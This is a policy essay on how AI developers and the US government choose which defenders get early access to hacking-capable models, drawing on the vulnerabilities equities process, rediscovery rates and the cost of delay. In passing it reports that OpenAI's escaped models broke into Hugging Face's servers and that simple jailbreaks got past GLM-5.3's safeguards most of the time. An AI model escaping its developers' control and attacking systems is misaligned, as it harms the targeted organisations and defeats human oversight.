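| Applicants | Customers admitted | Non-customers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong login security | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Weak login security | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
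| All | 390 of 500 (78%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

Overall, the developer admits customers almost twice as often as other applicants, but it treats equally secure applicants alike. If it had admitted 60 of the 100 customers with weak security instead of 30, safety could not easily explain the difference. A researcher could also compare admission rates for companies that compete with Claude Security or Codex Security, and how long each group waited.

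Decisions that cost the developer money would reveal even more about its motives. If poor login security had led Anthropic to refuse a bank that spends $50 million a year with the company, that would be strong evidence of a safety motive. Timing would also help, because a developer that cares about safety should widen access when a new safeguard is ready, whereas one that cares about sales might do it when a competitor does. OpenAI expanded Trusted Access a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, but this fits either motive because OpenAI may have been planning the expansion for months.

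Only the developers hold the applications, so for now nobody else can make these comparisons.

### What the auditors' rules changed

Company auditors had a similar conflict of interest. They check a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Arthur Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged the accounts. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

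The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their auditors but barred auditors from selling audit clients bookkeeping, computer-system design and several other services. It also gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring auditors, required the lead partners on an audit to rotate after five years, and created a board to inspect audit firms. In 2023 that board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined. They choose many audits because they look risky, so the typical audit is probably better, but the figure suggests that someone still needs to check auditors' work even when independence rules are in place.

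An audit firm can give up consulting to remove a conflict of interest and still be an audit firm, but a developer cannot give up selling models. It can, however, separate its sales staff from the people who decide which defenders get access.

### Remedies

Recusal would mean that the staff who review applications never see what applicants spend, and that sales staff cannot contact them about a pending case. Reviewers' bonuses should not depend on sales. Someone outside the company could decide applications from its competitors and large investors, much as another judge would have heard the canal case. That person would need to know enough about the model to judge the risk, as a retired security chief might.

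Published criteria let outsiders notice when a decision departs from them. Developers should also publish which partners are investors, but disclosure alone can backfire. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

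**An outside audit** would compare customers with non-customers. The auditor would need every application, including the refused ones, and the right to publish the totals. The developer should pay for the audit, but someone else should choose the auditor. At Anthropic, the trustees could do this. The government is not obviously an independent alternative. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

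**Access on equal terms** would require the developer to offer the same model, price and start date to every applicant that meets the conditions, including competitors. The developer could not require applicants to buy an Enterprise plan. This would help companies such as SentinelOne most. It would help Northfield less, because $32,500 a year is a noticeable expense for a security team of four, though trivial for a bank. Credits based on need would help Northfield more than an equal price.

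The government could reduce the value of trusted partner status by letting partners use a model early only to repair existing systems, not to develop new products. This rule would be easy to apply to a water utility but much harder to apply to a company like CrowdStrike, which sells defences, because an improvement to its product may be both a repair and something new to sell.

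## Whether a government that hacks can fairly choose defenders

Developers have a stake in who gets their models because they sell them, and the US government has one because it breaks into computers as well as protecting them. Its agencies use software flaws to spy on foreign governments, track criminals and disrupt other countries' hackers, and each flaw is useful to them only until someone fixes it.

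Officials call these competing interests *equities*. Suppose Northfield's infusion pumps run an operating system that an unfriendly navy also uses on its ships, and the NSA secretly knows of a flaw that lets it break in. If the pump maker gets early access to a model and finds the same flaw, 900 hospitals receive a patch. The operating system's maker then fixes the flaw for everyone else, the navy installs the update, and the NSA loses its access to the ships. An official choosing between the pump maker and a payroll company therefore has a reason to prefer the payroll company, even though its software doesn't affect patients.

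This differs somewhat from the canal case, where the judge owned the shares himself, because the public also benefits from knowing where the ships are. A government that weighs spying against hospital security is therefore doing its job. The process becomes unfair if the people who want to keep the flaw open also make the decision, or if outsiders can't tell how they made it.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

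Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a newly discovered flaw to the software's maker or keep it for its own use. It kept the process secret until 2014, when it denied a press report that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. Dark Reading (2017) linked the demand for openness to the Shadow Brokers, a group that had leaked the NSA's attack tools.

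| Step | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that found the flaw describes it, names the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| Notice | The secretariat tells the other agencies | One business day |
| Response | Agencies with a stake agree or object | Five business days |
| Discussion | Agencies that object try to reach agreement with the one that found the flaw | Seven business days |
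| Decision | The Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by vote | At a monthly meeting, or sooner |
| Disclosure | The agency that found the flaw tells the software's maker | Seven business days, where possible |
| Review | The board reconsiders each flaw it kept | Every year |

The ten departments and agencies on the board include the CIA, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Pentagon, which contains both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. No company, hospital or member of the public has a seat. The NSA, which perhaps has the most to lose from disclosure, also serves as the secretariat. It receives submissions, notifies the other agencies and keeps the records, but the role carries no extra vote.

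Under the charter, the board should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a patch. They also consider how valuable the flaw is for spying, whether another method would work as well, and how disclosure would affect relations with industry and allies. The charter does not weight these factors, so two honest boards could decide differently about Northfield's pumps.

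The board can also choose a middle course, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling only selected organisations about it. When it tells only selected organisations, it is already choosing defenders, though they receive knowledge of one flaw rather than access to a model.

Agencies don't have to submit a flaw for review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. They only have to tell the board's chair about it. Sellers ask for such agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers flaws that other people are especially likely to have.

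Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own equities process in 2018. Like the American process, it presumes disclosure and, at least once a year, reviews the flaws it keeps secret. But an official from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, usually chairs its board, and the centre's chief executive leads the committee that oversees the process. These defenders have more control than their American counterparts, though they still work for the agency that does the hacking.

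### The 39 flaws disclosed in 2023

The US government has published one official count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new to the process. The board had withheld the other 10 in earlier years, then reversed its decision. The office does not know how many of the 39 the makers patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

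Officials have said that they disclose over 90% of the flaws that go through the process. At that rate, the board would have kept at most three flaws while disclosing the 29 new ones. If it disclosed only half, it would have kept another 29, and the published page would be the same.

The 10 older flaws suggest that the stock was larger than one year's figures imply. A board that kept three flaws a year would need more than three years to accumulate 10. This fits a 2016 estimate by Columbia University researcher Healey and a class of graduate students that the government kept only a handful of flaws each year and held dozens in total. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Zero Day that each time the board had reviewed the 10 flaws before, it must have decided that the risk had not risen enough to stop using them.

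An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the page, said the public still cannot tell how often the agencies that attack outvote those that defend. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021), a memo for the think tank Third Way, had concluded that the process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. Only the duty to report to Congress is law, so a president can rewrite the rest. Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration could reverse the default and keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

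The government has also ignored its own rules. From 2010 to 2013 the agencies did not follow the process, and only the NSA reviewed its flaws at all, according to Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser. *After the Flood* (2026), which Daniel wrote with Healey, argues that the coming surge of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process. No administration has published a new charter since 2017.

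### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known failure of secrecy involved a flaw in Windows file sharing. The NSA built an exploit for it, EternalBlue, and reportedly used it for over five years. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company that someone had stolen the exploit. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, attackers whom the US government later identified as North Korean used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment.

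WannaCry disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts and led them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, according to the UK's National Audit Office. In November, The Washington Times (2017) described the new charter as a response to concerns about hoarded flaws and the attacks that followed the loss of the tools.

EternalBlue is strong evidence that a government can lose exploits it keeps secret. It is weaker evidence that disclosure alone would have protected the hospitals, because the patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, most of the hospitals' computers would probably have had the fix by 2017, and many newer ones would never have had the flaw.

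Using a secret exploit can reveal it, just as theft can. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used its own version of NSA tools at least a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an attack it had observed.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

A secret flaw is safest to keep if nobody else can find it. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, tried to measure how often others do by examining more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. The underlying flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years before someone disclosed or removed them, and outsiders found about 5.7% of those in a stockpile each year.

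Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied over 4,300 reported flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They estimated that for 15% to 20% of them, at least two people found the same flaw independently within a year.

RAND's 5.7% is probably too low because it counts only discoveries that became public and misses any that a foreign spy agency also kept secret. The 15% comes from flaws reported to browser makers, in software that many people were searching at once, so it may be too high for an obscure pump controller.

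If the annual chance of rediscovery, *r*, stays constant, the chance that someone else has found a flaw within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 5.7% a year, the chance after three years is 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%.

| Annual rate | Found by others after 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 16% | 34% | 12 years |
| 15% (Herr, Schneier and Morris's lower figure) | 15% | 39% | 68% | 4 years |
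| 50% (assumed) | 50% | 88% | 99% | 1 year |

Nobody has measured an annual rate for 2026, and the 50% is only an assumption, but there are good reasons to think the rate has risen. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's effect on vulnerability research, reports that public records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Among severe flaws of known age, those at least ten years old, which are the most useful to keep secret, came to light 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

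In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the embargo ended. Nearly 70% of websites run on PHP (Quintin, 2026, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*). Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

Experiments support this. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ordinary models could find flaws that an AI system had already found in real software. No single run found most of the flaws, but repeated runs together did, and using several different models worked even better. The researchers gave the models the files that contained the flaws, so an attacker starting with a whole operating system would have a harder search.

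Some security teams have changed their disclosure rules as a result. Google's Project Zero has told software makers that it will shorten the wait before it publishes the flaws it reports, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers have become more likely to discover a flaw during that wait. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that secrecy matters much less now that attackers can use their own models to find flaws.

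Actual attacks have changed more slowly. Lbath and colleagues found that the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in the government's catalogue of exploited flaws had not shortened. But the catalogue misses secret attacks, which matter most here.

A higher rediscovery rate weakens the case for secrecy. If a criminal finds the flaw, the government has left its own hospitals exposed to a flaw it knew about, and if a defender finds it, the maker fixes it and the NSA loses the tool anyway. An annual review also becomes too slow. At RAND's rate, someone else finds about one in 17 of the flaws kept secret between reviews. At 50% a year, the board would have to meet about every 31 days to keep the risk that low.

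Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that if software contains a nearly endless supply of flaws, reporting one protects people less, because attackers will find another. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that old flaws were running out. But the same abundance makes each flaw easier for the NSA to replace. The agency would struggle to show an "overriding" interest in keeping a flaw if it could find a substitute within a week.

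### The offensive interest in early access

Spy agencies want the best models for the same reason defenders do. Four days before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) argued that the NSA and Cyber Command need access to models from every American AI company because nobody can predict which will lead.

Executive Order 14409 permits considerable overlap between government hacking and the choice of defenders. The NSA director designates covered models and, by long-standing practice, also commands Cyber Command. The Federal Register text lists "use" among the protections that should apply to the government's 30 days of early access, so a developer could ask officials to promise not to use its model for attacks. But the order does not require that promise, and it never mentions the equities process. The Congressional Research Service describes the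 review as time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

*Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that tests of Mythos found flaws in the government's own classified systems. That is defensive work, as is the red-teaming for which the NSA reportedly used the model. There is no public evidence that an agency has used early access to collect flaws for attacks, or has kept a company off the partner list to keep such a flaw from being fixed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the list and the usage logs are secret and such evidence would be unlikely to come out.

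The NSA still has an incentive to delay some defenders' access. Suppose it finds a flaw in a foreign company's routers on the first day of its 30 days of early access to a model. If the router maker becomes a trusted partner on day 31, it can run the same model on its own code and will probably find the flaw soon. If it has to wait another six months for general release, the NSA may have six more months to eavesdrop. An official could give a good reason for excluding the company, such as its ties to a foreign government, and outsiders could not tell whether that was the real reason. The NSA would also benefit from a low threshold for covered models, which would give it early access to more of them.

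The equities process should catch some of this, because a flaw that officials find with a new model is newly discovered and must go to the board. But there may be a loophole. The charter makes an exception where an agreement with a private company restricts what the government can disclose, and under the June order officials are expected to accept non-disclosure terms from developers. Those terms presumably protect the developer's secrets, not other companies' bugs, but neither document makes this clear, and an agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret could argue that the exception applies.

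The NSA may also learn of flaws that companies report for fixing to Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse. Participation is voluntary, but a foreign software maker might be as wary of Gold Eagle as Microsoft was of partners that must report flaws to their governments. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts have doubted the programme for other reasons, but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

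### The case for involving the attackers

Agencies that break into networks know which weaknesses matter. Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's main hacking unit before becoming the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, told a security conference that his teams put in the time to know a target's network better than the people who built it. If Northfield and a water utility both applied for early access, someone with that experience could probably tell which of them foreign hackers were already studying, and which could keep them out with a cheaper fix.

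When Joyce published the 2017 charter, he also defended keeping some flaws secret, arguing that the government needs a few to act against extremely capable adversaries who might otherwise go undiscovered. That is a serious reason, since the hackers under surveillance may be planning to attack hospitals.

The NSA does not always put spying first. An official told reporters that the government had given up "really exquisite capabilities" for the sake of defence, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw that let attackers disguise malicious programs as trusted ones, and publicly took credit for the report, though it could have used the flaw itself for years.

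The NSA's knowledge of threats is a good reason to ask it which systems are in danger, but a weaker reason to let it decide who gets protection, because it can share that knowledge without a vote on the list. A board could hear and record the NSA's advice and then make the choice itself, as a court does with an expert witness. The NSA would have to reveal some secrets to the board, but the equities process already requires that.

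A narrower rule in the access agreement could require agencies to report every flaw they find during the 30 days to the software's maker by a fixed date, and to publish the total. They would then have no reason to keep a company off the list to protect those new flaws. But they would still have older flaws to protect, and a trusted partner might find one that the NSA has used for years, as the pump maker would in Northfield's case. To remove that incentive too, the government would have to bar anyone responsible for the older flaws from helping to choose partners.

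## Whether there is time for a fair procedure

Publishing reasons, getting an independent review and hearing an appeal all take time, and a gatekeeper that wants to skip these steps can argue that attackers will not wait.

### The argument from urgency

Consulting the public, checking applicants and hearing appeals takes weeks or months, while attackers can exploit a new flaw within days. The argument is that a gatekeeper that stops for a fair procedure therefore protects nobody, and that the right to decide should go to whoever can decide fastest.

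Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, contrasts attackers, who use stolen accounts, leaked models or whatever else works, with American defenders, who must get through authorisation, procurement, compliance and audit. The main example is Hugging Face, whose security team had to work out in July how intruders, later identified as OpenAI's escaped models, had got into its servers. When the team gave the attack commands it had recovered to commercial AI services, their safeguards blocked the analysis. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to military commands and, as the article acknowledges, has a commercial interest in the access rules. But the example is a good one, because a team in the middle of a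 break-in cannot wait even a week for approval.

The usual reply is that defenders should not have to apply for access during a break-in. Northfield's emergency departments treat the sickest patients first without consulting anyone, because doctors agreed on the triage rules beforehand, and the hospital can review a nurse's decision the next day. A gatekeeper could likewise vet Hugging Face's team before an attack and hear complaints afterwards.

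The argument also treats two periods as one. The few days attackers take to exploit a flaw start when someone publishes it, and by then there is usually a patch that Northfield can install without any AI model. Early access helps mainly with flaws that nobody has published yet. A slow procedure uses up time from the head start that early access gives, which lasts for months.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

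Google's security researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 it was minus one day, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a day before the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, puts the 2025 average at about minus seven days.

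A few zero-days that attackers used for months can pull an average like this below zero, and the average covers only flaws that somebody exploited. It therefore does not mean that attackers exploit the typical flaw before its patch is released. It still strengthens the case for early access, since finding a zero-day first is the surest way to stop attackers from using it.

Attackers are also exploiting more flaws. The security company Rapid7 (2026) confirmed attacks on 146 newly published flaws of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

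Defenders have been getting slower at patching. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38%. The data end in October 2025, so this year's AI models cannot have caused the slowdown. CPO Magazine links it to a 50% rise in the number of critical flaws that organisations had to patch.

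The newest evidence on how fast attackers move is mixed. Lbath and colleagues found no general decrease in 2026 in the time before a flaw joins CISA's list, but some attacks have been very fast. Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, reported that in September attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, which software teams use to store their code, one day after its disclosure. CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*.

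An experiment suggests that this speed could become common. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, the successor to Hugging Face's model, fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model produced a working attack on each of six Firefox releases. Its fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost over $100,000, and a similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed. The result shows that a modestly funded attacker could do this to some software, but the experiment did not measure how many attackers are doing so.

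For a hospital, the dangerous period is often the six weeks or so between a patch's release and its installation, and deciding faster which defenders receive the capability would not shorten it.

### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Other estimates measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, since criminals can run open-weight models unmonitored. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's February model on short hacking tasks but only Anthropic's model from the previous November on long simulated attacks. The US Commerce Department's CAISI also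 put GLM-5.2 level with the February model. AISI added that these results could not be used to predict when open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April.

The next Chinese model came close within weeks. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights, the files needed to run the model, for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that schedule, anyone could download the model from about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100%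 of the time.

If Fasano and colleagues are right, the head start lasted less than five months and ended within three months of Anthropic's forecast. The forecast was about many companies, so one model does not refute it, but anyone who had planned around the forecast would have run out of time.

GLM-5.3 may not have caught up entirely, though. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a reason to stress the danger of GLM-5.3. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, found GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before the release of Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own scores put GLM-5.3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known flaws and behind it at building exploits. The remaining gap is probably closing. Early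 test results suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro may be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, and its Chinese developer planned to release its weights in early November.

For the next model, it would be sensible to plan for a head start of four to seven months, though someone who steals a defender's login could end it sooner.

People also disagree about how much the end of the head start matters. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued this autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but not a different kind of danger. After "Black October", a run of critical flaws in widely used software, he largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted to being nervous about it.

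### What a month's delay costs

The share of the head start that a procedure uses up is its length divided by the length of the head start.

| Length of procedure | Three-month head start | 143 days | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 30 days | 33% | 21% | 16% | 8% |
| 90 days | 99% | 63% | 49% | 25% |

A 90-day procedure would be a serious mistake unless the head start lasted a year. With a six-month head start, the delay from a 30-day procedure would be harmful but tolerable. Executive Order 14409 already lets the government keep a model for 30 days before other trusted partners get it. If officials can spend a month on their own review, they cannot easily say there is no time to hear from a hospital that was refused access.

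Many defenders would lose less than these percentages because they are short of people to fix flaws. Suppose the pump maker can fix 10 serious flaws a week and already knows of 60 unfixed ones. Over a 20-week head start it will fix 200, whether it gets the model on the first day or four weeks later, since it can spend those four weeks on the backlog. The delay hurts it only if the model would have found more urgent flaws than those in the backlog. Suppose instead that a browser maker can fix 100 flaws a week, has no backlog, and finds 10 a week with the model. If it waits four weeks, it will fix 160 flaws instead of 200, losing the full 20%.

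Mozilla was closer to the browser maker in this example. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April with Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Waiting until May might have delayed nearly 400 fixes. Mozilla credits both the models and its own better techniques for steering them, so it might still have made some of those fixes with a weaker model. Most volunteer maintainers are closer to the pump maker because they have more reports than they can handle.

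Delay does more harm than the pump maker's example implies, for two reasons. First, many Glasswing partners use the model to write patches, so a company that waits for the model may also repair its old backlog more slowly. Second, customers install patches late. If the median customer takes 43 days, the pump maker has to release its fixes by day 100 of a 143-day head start for half its customers to have installed them by the end. A 30-day wait uses up 30% of those 100 days, compared with 21% of the full 143. A gatekeeper that cannot answer everyone quickly should therefore answer software suppliers first, provided they can show that they have engineers free to fix what they find.

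### Procedures that save time

Most of the delay can fall before the head start begins or after a defender has started work.

| Design | How it saves time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing criteria | People argue about the rules before a model is ready | A new model may do something the rules did not foresee |
| Pre-approved list | The gatekeeper vets defenders between releases | Newcomers miss it |
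| Provisional access, then review | Defenders start after a short check | An impostor keeps whatever it has learned |
| Expiry date | A restriction can start at once because it will lapse | Officials may renew it out of habit |
| Deadline for reasons | A refused applicant can correct a mistake within days | The gatekeeper may miss the deadline |

Pre-approval would save the most time. Developers now release a stronger model every few months, and an applicant's identity, login security and patching record change little between releases. If Northfield passed a 30-day check in March, it would lose none of the head start on a model released in April. The linux-distros list can work within a 14-day embargo partly because its administrator vets members before flaws are reported. But a list made in advance favours organisations that knew to apply, so the gatekeeper should reopen it on fixed dates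 and announce those dates to small hospitals and maintainers.

Provisional access suits applicants who were left off the list. In the earlier example, an identity check admitted 9,405 honest applicants and 10 malicious ones. If that check took two days and a full review took 30, provisional access would give about 940 genuine defenders an extra 28 days for each attacker who got the same. But an attacker could find many vulnerabilities in 28 days with a model that builds exploits, and would still have them after losing the account. The gatekeeper could limit the damage by offering provisional users only a scan of code they can prove they own, as Anthropic's Claude Security does.

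Short deadlines are feasible. The US equities process gives agencies five business days to object, and Anthropic aims to answer applicants in seven. If CISA can expect federal agencies to patch GitLab in three days, a gatekeeper can write a one-sentence reason in the same time. The rule also has to cover missed deadlines. If silence counts as refusal, a gatekeeper can reject people by ignoring them. If it counts as approval, criminals will flood the gatekeeper with applications until some slip through. Automatically sending late cases to a different reviewer would be safer.

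### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

An official who claims there is no time for debate may be right, but the claim also increases the official's power. Security scholars call this *securitisation*. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how a leader presents an issue as a threat to survival and, if the audience accepts this, gains permission to break the usual rules. They worried that, even when the threat is real, the issue then leaves ordinary politics, where people can bargain, object and demand reasons, and may not return.

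In her RUSI commentary, Hurel applied the idea to AI. She accepted that advanced models deserve some security attention and that there are reasonable arguments for staged release. But she objected that a small group increasingly decides who may use the models, and when, on terms outsiders cannot see. She also warned that the focus on the most advanced models could distract from basic measures such as login controls and resistance to phishing. Mandiant's experience supports this warning, since Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to basic human and systemic failures.

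The government lifted its June controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, which shows that an emergency measure can end quickly. But US export controls, the kind of power behind the June letter, have also depended on emergency powers for much longer. Congress let the main law behind them lapse in August 2001. For the next 17 years, presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually, until Congress passed the 2018 Act. The controls may well have been worth keeping, but the emergency let Congress avoid deciding whether to keep them.

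Those renewals also show the limits of an expiry date. A declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a signature. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which expanded the FBI's power to obtain business records after the September 2001 attacks, would expire unless Congress voted to extend it. Congress extended it several times, tightened it in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020. The power lasted over 18 years, so requiring a vote does not guarantee a quick end, but it did force legislators to defend the power in public.

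Restrictions on access to an AI model could expire after a specified event instead of on a fixed date. The main reason to keep a model from thousands of honest defenders is that attackers do not have anything as good. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. That was premature, given AISI's July results, but whether open-weight models have caught up is the right condition. A gatekeeper could promise that once an independent laboratory finds that an open-weight model has similar ability, every restriction on the restricted model will lapse within 30 days unless someone other than the gatekeeper agrees to extend it. Under that rule, the release of GLM-5.3 in August would have obliged Anthropic and the White House to justify any limits on Mythos Preview they still wanted to keep.

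## What is owed to people outside the deciding state

A foreign defender can lose most of a head start while waiting for an answer from the United States. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. That was 156 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and about two weeks after Z.ai was due to let anyone download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers considered similar to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is newer, so the access was still useful, but the EU had missed most of the head start that access was meant to provide.

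The EU's roughly 450 million residents could do little about this. An American patient who dislikes the list can at least write to a senator or vote for someone else. A German patient whose hospital runs the same software faces the same attackers but has no vote in the country that decides.

### What a shared patch reaches

The usual reply is that software is shared, so it matters little where the defenders are. Mozilla's April fixes to Firefox reach anyone who updates the browser, whether in Lagos or Ohio. Anthropic made a similar point in June, noting that most of its new partners provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own.

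How far this answers the complaint depends on what software people use and whether they update it. Suppose a public hospital in Zambia has 100 serious flaws in its systems, 70 of them in software used worldwide and 30 in a records system that a local firm wrote. Partners with early access write patches for 50 of the 70. The hospital has two technicians, who install 60% of the patches before attackers start using the flaws. That closes 30 flaws and leaves 70 of the original 100 open. A better-staffed hospital that installed 90% of the patches would close 45.

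The remaining 70 flaws need different remedies. Giving American companies more access might fix the 20 in shared software that have no patch yet. The hospital needs more technicians to install the existing patches for another 20, which became more dangerous when those patches were published. The 30 in the records system will stay open unless the local firm, or someone working for it, gets a good enough model.

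Some software is used mainly in poorer countries. Health ministries in dozens of them collect their statistics with DHIS2, an open-source system developed at the University of Oslo. Giving its maintainers access could protect more people than giving access to any single hospital. Anthropic has not named the organisations it added in June, so outsiders cannot tell whether the maintainers are among them.

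### Who should have a say

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the broadest answer in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He noted that people cannot settle by a vote who is entitled to vote, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. He argued that the best basis is to include everyone whose interests a decision might affect, rather than only those it does affect, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Goodin recognised that, taken strictly, this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

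The principle fits early access well, since a flaw in a common operating system exposes people in every country that uses it. It is harder to apply to a hospital in Tehran, where patients are as exposed as Northfield's but the government that would speak for them also employs hackers. Giving that government a say in who gets access could help it attack hospitals elsewhere, but excluding it would leave the patients unrepresented. A partial solution is to let an international health body argue for Iranian patients when a gatekeeper sets its criteria, without giving anyone in Tehran access to the model.

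A narrower principle gives a say only to people who are subject to the power being used. The philosopher Nancy Fraser defended a version of it in *Scales of Justice* (2008). It explains why Canadians have no right to vote on American interest rates, even though those rates affect them a great deal, but it also gives some foreigners a strong claim. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state that closes its border uses force against outsiders as well as citizens, and so owes both a justification. The June directive was aimed at "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". An engineer from Toronto who worked at Anthropic in San Francisco paid American taxes and obeyed American law but had no vote, and lost access to the company's own product.

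The political philosopher David Miller replied to Abizadeh that stopping people from doing one thing is not coercion if they keep plenty of other choices. His reply has some force, because a German bank that lost Mythos 5 in June could still use OpenAI's models. The Zambian hospital is the hard case for this principle. No American official gave it an order, and probably none thought about it. On this view the United States owes the hospital nothing, though the hospital may be more exposed than anyone the directive mentioned.

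Finally, states may put their own citizens first. Goodin himself defended this in an earlier article, *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He thought everyone has duties to everyone else, but that people carry them out better by dividing them up. A hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor, because patients would do worse if every doctor gave each of them a few seconds a day. In the same way, each government looks after its own citizens.

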